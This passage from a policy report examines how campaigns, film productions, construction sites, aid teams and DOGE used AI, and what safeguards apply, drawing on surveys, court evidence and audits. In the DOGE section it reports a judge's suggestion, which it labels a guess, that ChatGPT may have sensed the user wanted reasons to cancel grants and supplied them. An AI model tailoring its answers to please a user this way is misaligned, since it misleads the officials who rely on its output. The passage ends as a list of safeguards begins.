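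### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Gueorguieva and colleagues did not examine video, where campaigns spend much of their money. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, began counting AI ads in the 2026 elections for Congress and state offices. It had found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in 2024.

| Date of count (2026) | AI ads found | Spending on them | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
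|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| October 11 | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |

The Wesleyan Media Project published the May figures in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and the September figures in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October count comes from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), and the October disclaimer rate from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), published after the election, cites the journalism institute Poynter for total spending but gives no final number of ads or disclaimer rate.

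All these counts are too low. The project's staff find AI ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and visual signs of AI. They catch obvious deepfakes, meaning video of someone doing or saying something they never did, but can easily miss an AI-generated handshake that replaces stock footage.

The same method probably overstates how common disclosure is, because a search for disclaimers finds labelled ads easily, whereas an unlabelled ad is counted only if someone notices the AI. The project's staff had only just begun checking ads themselves in May, so part of the fall in disclosure from 48% to 31% may reflect a better search for unlabelled ads.

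The share of ads with a disclaimer kept falling. The rounded percentages imply that only about 15% of the 56 ads added between September and October had one. The share might have been expected to rise, because many state laws apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. The decline could be an end-game effect, but an ad that the project found in October may have first run in August, and sponsors in states without disclosure laws may have bought more of the later ads.

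The published figures do not separate candidates' own committees from party committees and other groups that last from one election to the next. This is a serious gap, because separate figures could show whether longer-lived organizations disclose more. Outside groups matter because they made up 16 of the 25 biggest spenders on political ads of all kinds in late May.

### Do incumbents hold back because they have more to lose?

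Comparing incumbents with challengers gives a rough test of the reputation argument. An incumbent who expects to run again has a seat and a record to protect, as first-term mayors did in Brazil, while many challengers will never run again. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared 6,285 candidates, accounting for party, funding, level of office, state, year and state law. They found that incumbents' AI scores were on average 0.014, or about 20%, lower than challengers'. Candidates for open seats, where no incumbent was running, scored in between.

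This fits the reputation argument, but other differences between the two groups could explain it equally well. Incumbents have experienced staff and years of photographs and speeches to reuse, and some of their website text may predate AI tools. A challenger may have to produce everything in a few months with a few volunteers. Lack of money does not seem to be the reason, since better-funded campaigns had slightly higher AI scores and the gap between incumbents and challengers did not vary significantly with funding. However, funding is a poor measure of a campaign's experience or of how badly a candidate needs attention.

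The gap is also small in absolute terms, about one or two of every hundred items a campaign publishes. More importantly, using AI is not misconduct, so a difference in how much people use it cannot show who uses it carelessly. Concern for reputation should not stop a challenger from asking a chatbot to improve a page about road repairs. The auditors in Brazil, by contrast, were looking at stolen public money.

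Researchers could test the argument better by comparing incumbents who may run again with incumbents seeking the last term the law allows. Both groups would have staff, name recognition and old photographs, but the second would have less of a political future to protect. The researchers would also need to count only deceptive or faulty uses of AI.

### State laws and the amount of AI

Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states passed laws that banned deceptive AI content in elections or required a label on it. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested whether candidates used less AI once their state's law was in force, compared with earlier candidates in that state and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. They found no clear difference for all offices combined (estimate −0.018 on a rescaled AI score, 95% confidence interval −0.059 to 0.023) or for state and city offices. Federal candidates used slightly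 less AI under such laws (estimate −0.035, interval −0.064 to −0.005).

The evidence for the federal result is weak. Of the 956 federal candidates the researchers list, 938 ran in 2024. That leaves only 18, all from special elections in 2023 and 2025, to show how candidates in the same state behaved under different rules. The researchers caution that their results are not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behavior.

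The other statistical model, which compares candidates in different states, gives the opposite result. Candidates in states with AI laws had slightly higher scores, by 0.003 where the law required disclosure and 0.009 where it banned deceptive content. The laws seem unlikely to have encouraged AI use. Legislators may have acted sooner where campaigns were already using more AI, and a comparison between states cannot separate that from the effect of the law.

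Even a successful law might not affect these scores. They count emails drafted with a chatbot as well as deceptive deepfakes, and a ban on such deepfakes gives campaigns no reason to stop drafting emails that way. In the AAPC's 2026 survey, only 15% of consultants were very familiar with state disclosure laws or proposals, while 30% were not very familiar or not familiar at all.

### Whether voters punish deception

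Voters could enforce good conduct if they turned against campaigns that misused AI. Greenwood reports an October 2026 poll in which 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) tested whether such disapproval has consequences, using three studies of more than 7,600 Americans in 2024. In the first, 1,199 people judged examples from a list of 15 campaign uses of AI. About 68% thought that deepfakes attacking an opponent violated norms, and 64% thought the same of deceptive automated calls. The figure was also 64% for automated interactions with voters, which the researchers had classed as routine campaign operations, so many people object to an AI caller even if everything it says is true.

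In the largest study, researchers told some of the 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents they recruited that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively, told others that Republican candidates had, and gave a third group no information. People disapproved of the deception, even by their own party, but the party's supporters, opponents and independents all did not rate it significantly lower. In a separate experiment, however, 38% of those who had read about deceptive campaign uses supported a complete halt to AI development and use, compared with 29% of those who had not.

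If a party's standing does not suffer when its candidates deceive people with AI, the party has little reason of its own to stop them. That makes it less likely that lasting organizations will discipline short-lived ones. Some of the harm falls instead on AI companies and honest users of AI. Party organizations have also made deepfakes themselves. The Express Tribune (2026) describes one from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, a permanent party body, that depicted James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. Its AI label was easy to miss.

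The experiments don't establish whether individual candidates lose support over their use of AI. A short text about unnamed candidates may not change people's firmly held opinions of the two main parties, but a voter who has just seen a particular candidate's fake video might react more strongly. The risk to candidates should be greatest in primary elections, where party loyalty doesn't protect them because their opponents belong to the same party.

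### Fear of losing this election

Fear of losing might restrain a campaign's use of AI even if the campaign will disband after November and nobody involved expects to run again. PolitiFact cites research from November 2025 which found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the media and the public. Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) reports that Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos in 2026 because they expected voters' concerns to make such videos a liability. Unlike concern for future business, this fear need not fade as the campaign nears its end, since a scandal in the last week could decide the vote.

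But the same pressure can encourage risk-taking. A candidate who is ten points behind in late October will probably lose anyway, so even a small chance that a fake video works may seem worth taking. A campaign can also reduce the risk of a backlash by hiding its use of AI. If disclosing AI use would certainly lose a campaign one point of support, and being exposed before the vote would lose it five, then hiding it loses less support on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. That chance falls as election day approaches because there is less time for anyone to find out, and discovery after the election loses the campaign no votes.

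The surveys somewhat favor the explanation that campaigns conceal their use of AI over the explanation that they hold back from using it. In the Campaigns & Elections survey, 59% of the professionals were at least somewhat concerned about a backlash from voters, yet most used AI several times a week and few always disclosed it to voters. Their concern may still have kept them from the worst uses of AI, but the survey would not show this.

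Candidates of both parties faced the same election day in November 2026, but in the October count Republican sponsors accounted for 81% of the AI ads and Democratic sponsors for 12%. This difference suggests that a short life is not the main influence on how boldly campaigns use AI. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to respond neutrally or favorably to AI ads because leaders such as President Trump had supported the technology. If he is right, campaigns limit their use of AI mainly when they expect their own voters to dislike it.

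This kind of restraint also depends on voters noticing. It may deter a campaign from showing a crude deepfake on television, but it does little to make anyone check an AI phone caller's instructions for honest mistakes.

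## AI in film productions, construction projects, disaster responses and temporary public bodies

Campaigns publish much of their work, but most film crews, construction crews, aid teams and government offices use AI on material that outsiders never see. Outsiders learn about this use largely from disputes, staff surveys, leaks and lawsuits. The most fully documented case is a temporary body inside the US government, because journalists, auditors and a court all examined it.

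### A smiling photograph in a documentary

Film-makers use generative AI to create images and effects and to copy performers' faces and voices. In July 2025 a Netflix executive told investors that *The Eternaut* was the company's first original production to include a generative AI sequence in its final footage, according to ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use*. This example shows little about risk because Netflix announced it and science fiction viewers expect invented images.

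Viewers of a documentary are more likely than viewers of other films to treat a photograph as evidence. *What Jennifer Did*, which Netflix released in 2024, is about Jennifer Pan, who was convicted of arranging an attack on her parents that killed her mother. The technology site Futurism alleged that the film's director used AI to make two cheerful pictures of Pan that matched a friend's description of her. NBCU Academy's *Welcome to the ‘Wild West’ of Generative AI in Documentaries* lists the signs Futurism pointed to, including mangled hands, distorted objects in the background and a front tooth that was far too long. Viewers watched the film for more than 26 million hours in its first week.

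Jeremy Grimaldi, an executive producer, denied using AI. He said the photographs were real and the film-makers had altered the background to protect the person who supplied them. According to The Mary Sue's *‘What Jennifer Did’ Producer Sparks More Confusion With Response To AI Allegations*, this did little to clear the matter up. An altered background would explain the distorted objects but not the tooth. Marketing-Interactive reports that some viewers defended the film because Pan's fingers also look strange in the genuine footage of her police interrogation.

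The headline of 404 Media's *Netflix Doc ‘What Jennifer Did’ Uses AI Images* presents the use of AI as fact, but the images' appearance alone can't establish that. People who judge a picture by eye can mistake a bad enlargement for AI. The original photographs and a record of the edits would settle the question. On many films, these files are on an editor's drive or with a contractor who has left, so a company that did nothing wrong may be unable to prove it.

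It is also unclear who chose the editing tool and whether anyone senior knew what it did. Around the time of the dispute, three archival producers presented draft guidelines on generative AI to other documentary-makers. Their main concern, according to 404 Media, was that undisclosed AI images would create a false historical record. Later filmmakers might reuse such an image without knowing where it came from, long after the first production company had closed. Netflix, which outlasts its productions, took much of the criticism, and its rules for partners now warn against fabricated content that viewers could mistake for real events.

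The worst plausible harm from digital copies of performers is that somebody reuses a face or voice without permission. The actors' contract sets terms for reuse, but the scan may still exist after the company that signed the contract has closed. A one-film company that keeps its rights has a reason to keep the scan too, and may eventually sell both. An actor scanned for a day's work would then have to find out who owns the file and whether the new owner knows what the actor agreed to.

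### Cameras on a building site

On construction projects, AI camera systems flag hazards such as a worker without a hard hat or someone too close to an excavator. Planning tools suggest the order of jobs and predict delays, and robots drill ceilings, mark out floors or photograph progress. The main contractor usually chooses the cameras and planning software, while a subcontractor may bring its own robot.

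The worst plausible harm is a death that somebody expected the system to prevent. A supervisor who receives alerts all day may walk around the site less often and miss an unguarded edge that the cameras do not cover. A planning tool could cause an accident less directly, by scheduling welding next to a room where another crew is using solvents. As at the gas-storage site, the people who draw up the timetable may not know about one of the hazards.

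A single project can hardly ever show whether such a system reduces injuries. If a site has 150 workers for ten months, and 2.5 of every 100 construction workers suffer a recordable injury each year, the site would have about three injuries on average. If the cameras prevented a fifth of them, the average would fall to two and a half, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A fair comparison would need roughly 110 such sites with the cameras and 110 without to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

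Only an organization involved in many construction projects sees enough sites to tell whether a camera system reduces injuries. A large contractor, an insurer or the camera vendor could pool the injury data, though the vendor has an interest in the result. Alerts accumulate much faster than injuries, but a fall in alerts does not necessarily show that a site is safer. Workers may have learned where the cameras point, or a manager may have raised the alert threshold to stop the interruptions. Without pooled injury data, a contractor who buys such a system is relying mainly on how it is supposed to work.

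The same cameras can record how long workers rest and whom they talk to. A subcontractor's employee may have no agreement with the company that runs the cameras, and may not know who keeps the footage after a joint venture closes. If supervisors use the footage to decide whom to hire again, workers could become less willing to stop and discuss a danger, much as fear for her reputation kept the hairstylist on the railway bridge quiet. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to question workers privately, and preferably again after they had moved to other sites.

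### Aid workers who bring their own AI

After a disaster, organizations can use AI to map damaged buildings from aerial images, choose which households receive aid, translate messages and send warnings. But individual aid workers mainly use it for writing, research, summarizing and translation. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports this finding from a January 2026 survey of 1,729 people in more than 120 countries. Fewer than 10% of respondents used AI for technical work such as coding, forecasting or analyzing satellite images.

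In the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's 2026 survey, 95% of respondents had used AI for work and 75% used it at least weekly, but only 23% said their organization had a formal AI policy. Another 16% said a policy was being developed, and 45% said there was none. About two thirds of those using AI for work relied on commercial tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 30% were using AI agents. *How are humanitarians using AI in 2025* (2025), an earlier report from the academy, calls the use of AI tools without an organization's approval or oversight "shadow AI". The 2026 figures don't show how much of the use was shadow AI, because a manager can approve a tool without a written policy.

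Tight funding is one likely reason relief teams use AI. *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, published by the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, argues that AI spreads because exhausted teams must help more people with less money. A free AI translation tool that works at any hour is useful to a relief team whether or not its headquarters has approved it.

AI policies were most common in the largest and most permanent organizations. Thirty-nine percent of respondents at United Nations agencies reported one, compared with 31% at international charities and 13% at local organizations, whose staff were the most likely to use AI daily. This pattern is consistent with weaker oversight in less permanent organizations, but local organizations also tend to have less money and fewer lawyers, and many have existed for decades. The published figures do not separate emergency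 coalitions from lasting bodies, so they do not show how much a short lifespan affects oversight.

The respondents were also volunteers, so people interested in AI were probably overrepresented. Nearly half of the respondents worked in sub-Saharan Africa, and some may not have known whether their employer had a policy. The share who reported a policy was 1.5 percentage points higher than in the 2025 survey of 2,539 people, but a change that small could easily be due to chance, even if both surveys had used random samples. The gap between AI use and policy is too large to be explained by chance.

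In 2026, 54% believed that AI had led to better decisions, up 16 points in about eight months, while the share who called themselves experts stayed near 3%. Staff can judge how much time a tool saves them, but they are less likely to learn about its mistakes. For example, a family that misses an aid distribution because of a bad AI translation may never speak to the person who used the tool.

The worst plausible harm from AI in a disaster response is that people in danger get no help or get a wrong instruction. Damage mapping shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a storm hits a town of 10,000 buildings and destroys 500. A model finds 90% of the destroyed buildings and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so it classifies nearly 95% of all the buildings correctly. But it flags 450 destroyed buildings and 475 that are still standing, so more than half of its flags are wrong, and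 it misses 50 destroyed buildings. Relief teams will discover the wrongly flagged buildings when they arrive, but they may have no reason to visit the 50 that the model missed.

An evaluation of a real deployment would therefore need to report both false positives and false negatives, and check a sample of the places the model had cleared. The same applies when a model helps choose households for aid, because a wrong exclusion is harder to notice than a wrong payment. A permanent mapping agency can make these checks between disasters and use the results next time. A volunteer who uploads drone photographs to a commercial service during the second night of a flood has no time to make them. The people on the ground usually have no contract with either the agency or the volunteer.

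### A public body with a closing date

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had a temporary organization at its center. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an order that renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and created the US DOGE Service Temporary Organization inside it. The temporary organization was to end on July 4, 2026. DOGE also included teams at individual agencies, and many team members were employees of those agencies.

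In November 2025, about eight months before DOGE's scheduled end, the government's personnel chief said that it "doesn't exist" as a centralized entity, though two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that it was still active. According to Fox Business' *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (2026), the website went offline at the official deadline, and DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion. E&E News reported that the White House budget director had told Congress there were no plans for a closing report. The US DOGE Service itself was not required to close.

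### Screening grants with ChatGPT

The most detailed account of an AI tool at DOGE comes from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026), in a May decision about cancelled grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities. The endowment's staff had already rated its grants by how closely they related to subjects that the president's orders targeted, including diversity, equity and inclusion. Two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then reviewed the grants themselves. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

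Fox concentrated on grants that the endowment's staff had considered unrelated to those subjects. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". The answer had to begin with yes or no and contain fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

ChatGPT labelled three projects as DEI: an effort to recover ancient Jewish writings from damaged manuscripts, a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Its explanation for the last label described the industry's influence on officials and did not mention race, sex or any other group.

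Because the endowment's staff had already cleared these grants, only a wrong "yes" could change the outcome, by putting a scholar's grant on the termination list. The judge suggested that ChatGPT may have sensed that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is a guess, and the words "at all" would have led to many positive answers anyway. The court chose its examples to illustrate the problem, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

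The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the final lists with ChatGPT's explanations in them, but nobody told him where the explanations came from. He testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate, and when lawyers showed him some of the explanations, he agreed that they made no sense. McDonald was in a position to check the lists, but he could not ask the right questions because he thought people had written them. Cavanaugh defended the descriptions as a thorough account of what each grant was about.

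### A contract tool built in two days

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, DOGE used AI to look for contracts to cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and showed it to half a dozen experts, all of whom considered it flawed. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, started on March 17, 2025 and finished a first version on his second day, with AI writing some of the code. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Lavingia said that nobody could read 90,000 contracts by hand in that time. (The department put the number at 76,000.)

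The tool used a language model to classify the service in each contract as essential or not, based on roughly the first 2,500 words. It marked more than 2,000 contracts as "MUNCHABLE", meaning the department could do without them. The model's instructions exempted direct patient care but did not explain how the department worked or which services the law required. The model therefore marked part of the department's own purchasing system as dispensable.

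In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica reported that the model had also misread the values of about 1,100 contracts. It put each at $34 million, for a total of more than $37 billion, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. Experts pointed out that the correct values were available in public databases, so the tool did not need AI to find them.

Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never recommend simply following the code's advice. He said department staff had corrected the errors and that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. The department's press secretary praised DOGE's work and said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision more than once. But employees told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a contract, in no more than 255 characters.

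ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had since cancelled. One covered maintenance of a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, and another paid for analysis of blood samples. The tool may not have caused the cancellations, because the department was looking for savings anyway and might have chosen the same contracts without it. The worst plausible harm is that a patient loses treatment because nobody recognized that a contract supported it, but ProPublica did not report such a case.

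Deadline pressure and ignorance of the subject seem to explain both tools better than the end-game effect does, as they did for the railway bridge in Georgia. Fox and Lavingia built their tools in March 2025, about sixteen months before the temporary organization was due to close. A permanent agency given the same 30 days might also have cut corners, though its staff would have known more about the grants and contracts.

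### Who holds the records

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 206 DOGE personnel who had held positions in the president's executive office (*DOGE*, August 2026). At least 128 had left those positions by January 31, 2026, five months before the closing date. An investigator who wants to know why someone worded a prompt a certain way may therefore have to find a former employee.

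Nine agencies gave GAO information about 64 of these people. Forty-nine had completed ethics training, but only 18 had completed recordkeeping training. Some of the others may have trained at another agency that had lent them out, so the number could be higher. The Defense Department had not trained any of its 16 because it did not offer the course to temporary staff of their type. It planned to require the training from July 1, 2026, three days before the temporary organization ended.

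The administration says that the US DOGE Service keeps its records under the Presidential Records Act. If that is right, the president controls them while in office. The National Archives has no formal role in managing them unless the president proposes to destroy some, and the public generally cannot request them until five years after the president leaves. Records that DOGE staff created as employees of an ordinary agency fall under the Federal Records Act. One person could work for both the US DOGE Service and an agency at once, and GAO found three who did so after first being on loan to the agency.

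Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, sued in February 2025 to make DOGE answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. DOGE replied that the act did not apply because it was not an agency. A district judge ruled that the act probably did apply, partly because DOGE seemed to hold substantial authority of its own. The Supreme Court halted the judge's order for documents and testimony in May 2025 and has now agreed to hear the government's appeal, according to Bracken (2026), in *Supreme Court to decide if DOGE records will stay hidden*. The court will probably rule in summer 2027, about a year after DOGE closed. In June 2025, the court's majority found the judge's order too broad, according to Kunzelman (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with Trump administration in lawsuit seeking records*.

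The duty to preserve presidential records is in dispute. After a Justice Department opinion against the Presidential Records Act, a judge ordered administration officials in May 2026 to follow the act and keep their text messages, including those on Signal. This is according to *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) by CREW, one of the plaintiffs. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that in October appeal judges pressed the government's lawyer on where the president's power over such documents would end.

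Auditors have not been able to supply the missing information. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), a separate report from September on data security, covers six agencies. Four said that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in all, but did not give GAO enough information to establish the extent of that access. Veterans Affairs, where Lavingia had downloaded contracts to his laptop, did not answer the question. GAO found that a DOGE team member at the Treasury had failed to secure information properly, but it found no evidence that DOGE staff at the National Labor Relations Board had entered the systems they had asked to use.

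The Office of Government Ethics normally reviews each agency's ethics program every three or four years. It told GAO that it had no plans to review the program at the US DOGE Service in the next four years, citing the restructuring and the end of the temporary organization. That organization lasted less than eighteen months, so it could easily have begun and ended between two reviews even if nobody had tried to avoid one.

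### Who supplied the tool and who could complain

The table compares the four settings. The construction entries describe likely arrangements and risks, because the reasoning above is based on how the tools work and not on measured injuries.

| Setting | Who brings in the tool | Worst plausible harm | Harmed party's contract | Basis for the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Often an editor, effects firm or production office | A false image passes as evidence, or somebody reuses a performer's face | Performers have one; a documentary's subject may not | One unresolved dispute from 2024 |
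| Construction | Main contractor or subcontractor | A worker dies from a hazard the system missed | Workers have one with their employer; passers-by have none | How the tools work |
| Disaster response | Often individual staff | People in danger get no help or a wrong warning | Usually none | A large survey of volunteers, without error rates |
| DOGE | Individual staff, in one case with models from the department | Patients lose a service they need | Grant holders and contractors had agreements with the agency; patients had none | Court evidence, leaked code and audits |

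Veterans Affairs is the clearest case of a permanent body supplying the AI, since Lavingia used OpenAI models available through the department. The models were old, and ProPublica's experts thought them unsuitable for the task. Approval of a model therefore did not ensure that anyone had approved what Lavingia built with it. The department's staff were probably more useful than its models, because they knew what the contracts were for and, if the official account is right, checked the list before anyone acted on it.

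McDonald could not question the use of a tool that Fox had brought in without telling him. Managers at relief organizations may often be in the same position, because many of their staff use commercial tools and few report a policy. The problem gets worse when a temporary organization closes, because the prompts may be in a personal account that nobody else can open.

People with a contract or grant are much more likely to expose a mistake. Scholars who lost their grants were notified, and their dispute produced the spreadsheets and testimony that revealed how Fox had used ChatGPT. The endowment still existed and had to respond to them. A veteran whose blood test came late might not connect the delay with a cancelled contract, let alone a language model, and a family missing from a damage map might not know the map existed. The known errors therefore probably overrepresent harm to people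 who had paperwork and a permanent institution to sue.

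## Safeguards inside the organization that uses the AI

Most advice on governing AI assumes a lasting organization with a standing committee, trained staff and a yearly review. A campaign that runs from February to November may end before its first yearly review, and probably employs nobody who has supervised an AI system before.

Even permanent public bodies find it hard to oversee AI. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six officials at six German agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025). These agencies had separate units or officers for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, who could veto a project. Well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it, and just one official described an AI-specific body with formal authority.

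Project teams consulted these units when something changed, such as the kind of data they were processing. Once a project was approved, the agencies generally did not treat oversight as ongoing. Relations between the teams and the units were often adversarial, and some officials admitted to "self-censorship", trimming a project before the compliance staff saw it. Schmitz and colleagues argue that this system will work badly for AI agents, which act too often for anyone to consult another department each time. They would give much of the supervision to the people whose work the agent assists, and keep some central control.

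A team of twenty already has nearly half of that arrangement, because the person who sets up the tool may sit beside the person who knows when the polls close. It lacks the other half, central specialists with a veto. The study is small, and all six officials had taken an AI course that Schmitz coordinated. But if permanent agencies lose track of a system after approving it, a short-lived organization has little to gain from copying them on a smaller scale.

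### Netflix's rules for its productions

A company that commissions many films can supply the missing specialists. Netflix, for example, has written guidance on generative AI for the film-makers, production companies and suppliers who work for it. According to Fortune (2026), its partners had used generative AI on 300 titles in 2026 by mid-July. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes the rules at length, and Marketing-Interactive's *Netflix sets guardrails for AI use in content production* quoted the same principles in June 2026.

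A production starts by telling its Netflix contact how it intends to use AI. It then checks that use against five conditions:

- The output does not copy identifiable features of material the production doesn't own, or infringe copyright.
- The tool does not store, reuse or train on the production's data.
- Where possible, the tool runs in a secure business environment.
- The generated material is temporary and will not be in the finished work.
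- The production is not using AI to replace or create performances, or other work covered by a union, without consent.

If all five hold, telling the contact may be enough. If the production answers "no" or "unsure" to any of them, it must consult the contact before proceeding. Netflix always requires written approval when the output includes final footage, a performer's likeness, personal data or someone else's intellectual property. It also publishes a matrix that sorts common uses by risk, as Cineuropa reports, so a crew member can often look up the answer.

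If an art director generates sketches of a police station to show the set builders, a message to the contact is probably enough because the sketches are temporary. If one of them is framed and hung on the finished set, it becomes part of the final footage and needs written approval. A fake news report that shows a real journalist needs approval even if it only plays on a television in the background.

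This design suits a short-lived company. The crew does not have to interpret copyright law, being unsure is reason enough to ask, and the contact will still work at Netflix after the production office has closed. But Netflix mostly learns what its partners choose to report. Mark Lezama, a copyright litigator at Knobbe Martens, thought the rules could reduce Netflix's legal and reputational risk but would depend on partners following them.

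The rules are also about creative material, where Netflix's own risk is greatest. An AI tool could meet all five conditions and still draft a shooting schedule that leaves an armorer too little time to check the guns.

### What the actors' union requires

SAG-AFTRA's rules apply to actors as they move from one employer to the next. Its members approved a new agreement with the studios on June 4, 2026, with 91.42% of returned ballots in favor, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The agreement runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the AI terms that negotiators had agreed to in May.

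Many of these terms concern digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a particular performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explained that, under the previous contract, the employer owned a replica made during a job but could use it only with the performer's consent and, in most cases, further payment. The new agreement extends the same protection to replicas that producers build from ordinary footage without scanning anyone. For films that start shooting on or after July 1, 2027, producers will also need consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica.

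Consent protects actors less when they need the job. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) told members that a producer could refuse to hire somebody who would not agree to a replica. The 2026 agreement requires producers to have a business reason they could state for a scan, but it does not automatically require them to disclose that reason.

For a one-film company, the most useful new term covers the sale of a performer's replica. The producer stays responsible for the performer's protections after the sale unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts those protections in writing, including arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond. This gives the producer a reason to involve the union before closing the company. But if the producer sells without approval and then dissolves the company, the responsibility stays with a company that no longer exists.

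The agreement treats "synthetics" more strictly. A synthetic is an AI-generated character that passes for a human performer but is not recognizable as any real one and has no human voice behind it. Producers say they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must notify the union, bargain over the use and show that the synthetic adds value over both a human actor and a digital replica. If a producer breaks these terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human actor would have earned.

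TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, considers the uncertainty itself a deterrent, because a company cannot know how an arbitrator will rule. That is plausible for a studio that will deal with the union again on many more films. A producer who plans to make only one has less reason to fear a bad precedent, but may still fear the delay. Crabtree-Ireland expects notice, bargaining and possible arbitration to take about a month, nearly as long as the *Midnight Rider* shoot was meant to last.

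None of this binds a producer who has not signed with the union. Small productions can sign, and SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026) explains to low-budget film-makers what has changed and how to sign. But producers sign because they want to hire the union's actors, which someone planning an entirely synthetic cast does not need to do.

### A safety adviser on each subsidized film

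California uses a tax credit to put safety specialists inside short-lived film and television productions. Any production that receives the credit under the state's current program, which runs from July 2025 to June 2030, must hire or assign a safety adviser for its filming in California, according to the California Film Commission's *Safety in Motion Picture Productions*. *The California State Safety on Production Pilot Program* (2023), from the Directors Guild of America, says that dozens of productions a year must comply.

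The adviser assesses risks in writing and plans how to reduce them. Within 60 days of the end of filming, the adviser must also send the Film Commission and the industry's joint safety committee a final report on what actually happened. *Safety Advisor Training*, from the industry training body CSATF, offers a course and sample documents. The final report form is six pages long and includes the name of whoever had overall responsibility for safety.

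Two features would transfer easily to AI. The production gets a trained person and a ready-made form, and the report goes to bodies that will outlast the production. The deadline also falls while the people involved can probably still remember the shoot.

It is too early to say whether the advisers prevent injuries. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 9152*, requires an outside organization to assess the final reports by June 30, 2029 and make nonbinding recommendations. Those reports come from advisers employed by the productions, and only from productions that received the credit. The evaluators will learn how the program worked, but to learn how many accidents it prevented, they would also need to find comparable films without advisers.

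### What EU law expects of a deployer

The European Union's AI Act makes no exception for organizations that will soon close. Since August 2, 2026, a deployer that publishes a deepfake has had to disclose that the content is AI-generated or manipulated, though the rule is lighter for evidently artistic works. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, conditions that an organization of twenty people can meet. A duty to ensure that staff sufficiently understand the AI they use took effect in February 2025.

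The Act's heavier duties apply to the uses it lists as "high-risk", which include screening job applicants, monitoring workers' performance and influencing how people vote. An AI caller that tries to persuade voters would probably count, while software that only plans canvassers' routes would not. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The table lists the main duties, with a judgment of whether a team of twenty could manage each.

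| Duty of a deployer in high-risk uses | Could twenty people meet it? |
|---|---|
| Follow the vendor's instructions for use | Yes, if somebody reads them |
| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it | They can grant authority in a day; training is harder |
| Use relevant and sufficiently representative input data, where they control it | Yes for a call script; only partly for a purchased voter list |
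| Monitor the system, suspend it if it poses a serious risk, and report the problem | Yes, while the project is running |
| Keep the logs they control for at least six months | Only if somebody holds them after closure |
| Inform workers, and people affected by certain decisions | Yes, with a standard notice |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights (mainly public bodies and private suppliers of public services) | Hardly, without a ready-made form |

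A small deployer can also take on much heavier duties by accident. If it uses an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose that the vendor did not intend, the Act treats it as the provider of a high-risk system. A campaign committee that rented an AI phone caller designed for dental appointments and used it to win votes could face the same technical documentation and risk management requirements as a software company, with almost no chance of meeting them before the election.

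### Five safeguards for an organization that will close

A short-lived organization that uses AI needs safeguards that it can set up within days and that do not depend on its own experience. The evidence suggests five, though nobody has tested them together.

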